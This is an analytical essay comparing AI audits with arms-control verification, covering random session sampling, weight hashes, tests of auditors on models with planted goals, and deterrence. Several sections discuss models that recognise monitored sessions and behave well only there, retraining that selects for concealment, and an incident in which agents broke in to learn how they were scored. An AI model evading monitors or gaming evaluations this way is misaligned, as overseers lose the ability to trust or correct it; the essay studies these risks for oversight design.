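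Inspectors could use cloud providers' billing records to check rented computers. These records already show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but they do not cover a company's own data centres. Ansari reports that classifiers using power and network data identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work.

### Random selection and access on demand

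Auditors could choose at random which internal versions to examine and which records of a model's work to read. If a model tries to get around its safeguards in one of every 10,000 internal sessions, auditors who read 30,000 sessions chosen at random have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. If they recognise only half of the attempts they read, they need to read 60,000 sessions for the same chance of recognising one.

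No team can read that much by hand. Two METR employees and another researcher had six days on site in total to investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They wrote that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". A sample is also not random if the company chooses it, and none of the arrangements announced so far includes a public rule for drawing a random one.

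Inspectors who work in a building all year have an advantage over visiting inspectors because they do not need to give notice. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Anthropic also encourages its employees to speak to METR as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks.

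OpenAI's terms are stricter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff can request more access during the work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who knows that the company will hear about the conversation may not start it. Iraq's insistence on sending officials to interviews had a similar effect, though OpenAI's reasons may be different.

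The EU's power to order access is the nearest equivalent to a challenge inspection, because a developer that refuses risks a fine. Unlike a state that requests a challenge inspection, the Commission does not risk a counter-inspection if it finds nothing. It might still hesitate to order access because doing so brings publicity and lawsuits, and if it rarely uses the power, companies may stop expecting it to.

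### Is the audited model the one in use?

Custody of evidence is easier to maintain for model weights than for plutonium, because comparing hashes involves no measurement error. Auditors can record a hash of the weights they examined and compare it with a hash of the weights the company's servers load. If the two match, the files are almost certainly identical.

The server's report is hard to trust because software that the company controls could report any number, so a chip would have to sign the record, as a Trusted Platform Module does at startup. The match also fails after even the smallest change to the model. Developers update their models often and compress the weights to run them more cheaply, and there is no agreed measure of how much a model can change before the audit no longer applies. Auditors would have to decide in advance which changes need a new audit.

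A matching hash also does not cover the instructions, tools and monitoring software around the model, which its safety partly depends on, or prove that the developer has no other model. For that, auditors need a complete list of training runs.

Developers could also keep sealed copies of old model versions and their records. Samples from Syria's stock helped investigators identify the source of sarin three years later. Similarly, a stored copy of a model would let auditors examine it again once they have better tools. Developers would have to protect these copies from theft for as long as they were worth stealing.

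### Testing the auditors

An examining body could test auditors the way the OPCW tests laboratories. It would give them a set of models, some with planted goals and some clean, without revealing which are which. It would then publish how many planted goals each auditor found and how many false alarms each raised.

Suppose an auditor must find the planted goals in at least nine of ten models to pass a test. An auditor with a detection probability d of 90% passes 74% of the time, and one with a d of 50% passes 1% of the time. So for goals like the planted ones, even a short test separates good auditors from poor ones reasonably well. The test should include the AI agents that auditors use, since the agents may do most of the reading.

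The body would need models that resemble the developers' best ones, and only the developers have such models. If the developers supplied them, they would know the answers to the tests. Manheim and colleagues mention that OpenAI, for example, had access to the questions and many of the answers of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark built by the research group Epoch AI. They propose an independent audit standards board because they think standards written by the industry lack credibility and fixed standards soon go out of date. Such a board could also run the tests.

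A registry such as California's can show the public who the auditors are, and a law such as Illinois's SB 315 can make audits mandatory, but neither shows how often an auditor would miss a hidden goal.

### Graded conclusions and recorded refusals

The IAEA words its conclusion according to what its inspectors could check. AI auditors could do the same.

| What the auditors had | Strongest conclusion from finding nothing |
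|---|---|
| Conversations with a released model | The listed tests drew out no sign of a hidden goal |
| Also the weights, and a d measured on planted goals | A hidden goal like the planted ones is less likely, by a stated factor |
| Also the data and versions that the developer declared | No sign of a hidden goal in the declared models |
| Also an independent check for undeclared training runs | No sign of a hidden goal in any of the developer's models |
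| Refused access to something they needed | No conclusion on the questions it affects |

Some evaluators already assess a developer's safety claims separately. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses the major claims of an Anthropic risk report on three dimensions, including whether the company provided adequate information, so readers can distinguish claims METR doubts from claims it could not assess. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify the developer's stated safety claims and report publicly on each. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect reasoning about subversion. The third claim is that something did not happen,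 so its strength depends mostly on how complete the company's records are.

Recording refusals is the most widespread practice. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access to internal models, says up front that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. In October METR proposed that all developers accept such transparency about limits on access.

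As with Iraq's missing records, how strongly a refusal suggests guilt depends on how often an innocent party would do the same. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a developer is hiding something, and that it would refuse a request 60% of the time if so. If innocent developers refuse 30% of requests to protect trade secrets, a refusal raises the chance from 10% to 18%. If they refuse only 5%, a refusal raises it to 57%. Standard access terms, agreed before anyone has a suspicion, would make innocent refusals rarer, so any refusal would be stronger evidence of hiding something. Until such terms exist, a refusal is better evidence that the audit was incomplete than that the developer is hiding something.

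### Can audits deter developers?

The threshold for deterrence applies better to a company than to a government because a company can weigh penalties. Suppose a company with an annual turnover of €40 billion could earn an extra €2 billion by hiding a problem and releasing a model early. The largest EU fine would be €1.2 billion. If the company also lost the extra revenue when caught, the probability of detection, d, would have to exceed about 63% to deter it. If it kept the revenue, even certain detection would not deter it.

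Developers can face costs beyond fines. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If a lawsuit, lost customers and a delayed release cost the company in the example €18 billion in total, a d of 10% would deter it. The White House accord adds no legal penalty, though breaking a public promise can be embarrassing.

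But deterrence can affect only the developer's decisions, such as whether to conceal an incident, leave a training run off a list or skip a test. It cannot prevent a model from acquiring a goal in training without anyone's knowledge, so auditors have to find such goals. A weak audit that deters cheating may therefore give good assurance that the company is honest but very little that its model is safe.

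Penalties can also discourage developers from looking for problems in their own models. If a company is punished only for problems it knows about, any problem it finds becomes evidence against it. Regulators can reduce this effect by penalising developers for failing to search or report, and by being more lenient about problems that developers find and disclose themselves.

### Can audits deter a model?

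A model acquires its goal in training, before any audit and without weighing the risk of detection. If it then pursues the goal without considering the consequences, an audit cannot deter it, just as a software test cannot deter a bug. The threat of retraining or withdrawal can deter a model that plans ahead, but only if its goal extends beyond its current task.

The opposing argument is that a model that does plan ahead might respond to monitoring as a cautious operator responds to random inspections. If it cannot tell which sessions are monitored, and loses enough when caught misbehaving, its best choice is to behave well in all of them. It would still have its goal but would not act on it, so developers could use it with some safety without having identified that goal.

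Deterrence depends heavily on the model not recognising when it is being watched. Suppose a 10% chance of being monitored is enough to deter misbehaviour. Developers who monitor 12% of sessions, and always notice misbehaviour in them, would then deter a model that can't tell which sessions are monitored. But if the model recognises half of the monitored sessions, it behaves well in those, and the chance of being monitored in the remaining sessions is only 6.4%, which is too low to deter it. The monitored sessions it recognised would still show no misbehaviour.

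Such recognition already occurs. Apollo Research reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, published in August 2026, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how their test was scored. Rost argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) that when a model adjusts its behaviour under evaluation, even full access to its weights and training records does not restore oversight. That may be too pessimistic about weights, since reading the model's activations might still reveal the adjustment, but the evidence on planted goals gives little reason to count on it.

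Audits could also improve concealment without any planning by the model. If developers retrain a model whenever an audit finds something, and stop when it finds nothing, they keep whichever version passes. That version may have lost the goal or only the signs that the audit looks for. Malware authors do this deliberately when they alter a program until no scanner flags it. Developers can limit the problem by keeping some audit methods out of the training loop and using them only for a final check, though each failed final check also gives away a little information.

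It therefore seems safest to count deterrence in favour of a company's honesty and give it no weight for the model.

### Proposals borrowed from arms control

Some researchers want governments to verify each other's AI development, as they verify nuclear material. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into four parts. Inspectors would check that declared models were produced as claimed, that test results on them are accurate, that all use of known data centres is accounted for, and that nobody has hidden data centres. As Iraq showed, checking declared activity does not make up for failing to check for undeclared activity.

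A violator will choose whichever part is weakest. If inspectors would detect cheating on the first three parts with 90% probability but a hidden data centre with only 10%, a state that knows this can hide a data centre and face a 10% risk of detection. Raising the 90% to 99% would not change that risk.

Baker and colleagues rely on redundancy, with six layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully built, would cover all four parts. If each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation and they failed independently, the six together would expose it 98% of the time. But Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to circumvent the three technical layers until research progresses substantially. The other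 three, which depend on people, would together expose the violation 88% of the time if they failed independently. That falls to 50% if they always fail together, because a government that can silence its whistleblowers can also coach its interviewees and mislead foreign spies.

One of the proposed checks closely resembles nuclear accounting. Sensors would estimate how much computing a data centre did, and inspectors would compare that with the total its owner declared. The arithmetic is the same as for Rokkasho, and so is the problem with scale. Suppose a data centre performs 10^27 operations a year and inspectors can measure this with an error of 1%. The smallest undeclared use that they would detect 95% of the time is about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25. They would detect a secret run at that threshold about 26% of the time. An error of 1% is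 optimistic for an estimate based on power use.

The hardware that would measure operations directly does not exist yet. Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most, including operation counters on the chips, are the least mature. By one estimate, developing them would take 18 months to four years, and deploying them widely would take four more. Ansari argues that they need only reveal tampering, as IAEA seals do, not prevent it.

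Others think it is too early for limits. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) suggests that governments begin with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness without requiring anyone to give anything up. The embedded evaluators serve a similar purpose between companies and the public.

### Objections to the comparison

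Accountants may notice stolen plutonium because less of it remains, but this kind of accounting can't detect the copying of a model's weights, which leaves the original intact. Most arms-control proposals for AI therefore track chips, which are expensive and hard to make. Tracking chips can show that a large training run took place, but it may miss a copied model, which needs far fewer chips to run than it took to train.

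Fujimoto and Benz stress that arms control relies on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. Two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, looked the same from outside, but a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable measurement distinguishes a model with a hidden goal from one without, and interpretability does not yet give evidence that all experts would accept. Training leaves a physical trace in electricity use and heat, but this shows only how much computing took place.

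Secrecy is a more ordinary obstacle, since arms inspectors face it too. The same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of a risk, which gives the company a legitimate reason to withhold what the auditors need. Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture may matter little for METR's present work, but an auditor who reads activations needs to know something about the architecture that produces them. Managed access suggests a compromise in which the auditors run their tools on the company's machines and take away only agreed results. The auditors would then have to trust those machines, so they would need planted cases to check that their tools still work there.

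Finally, IAEA inspections depend on consent, which North Korea withdrew after inspectors caught it cheating. AI companies can leave a voluntary arrangement more easily because they have no Security Council to answer to. They also choose their own evaluators, who may want to be invited back. The EU's powers do not depend on a company's agreement, but they cover only the EU market, so a developer that valued secrecy enough could avoid them by keeping a model out of that market.
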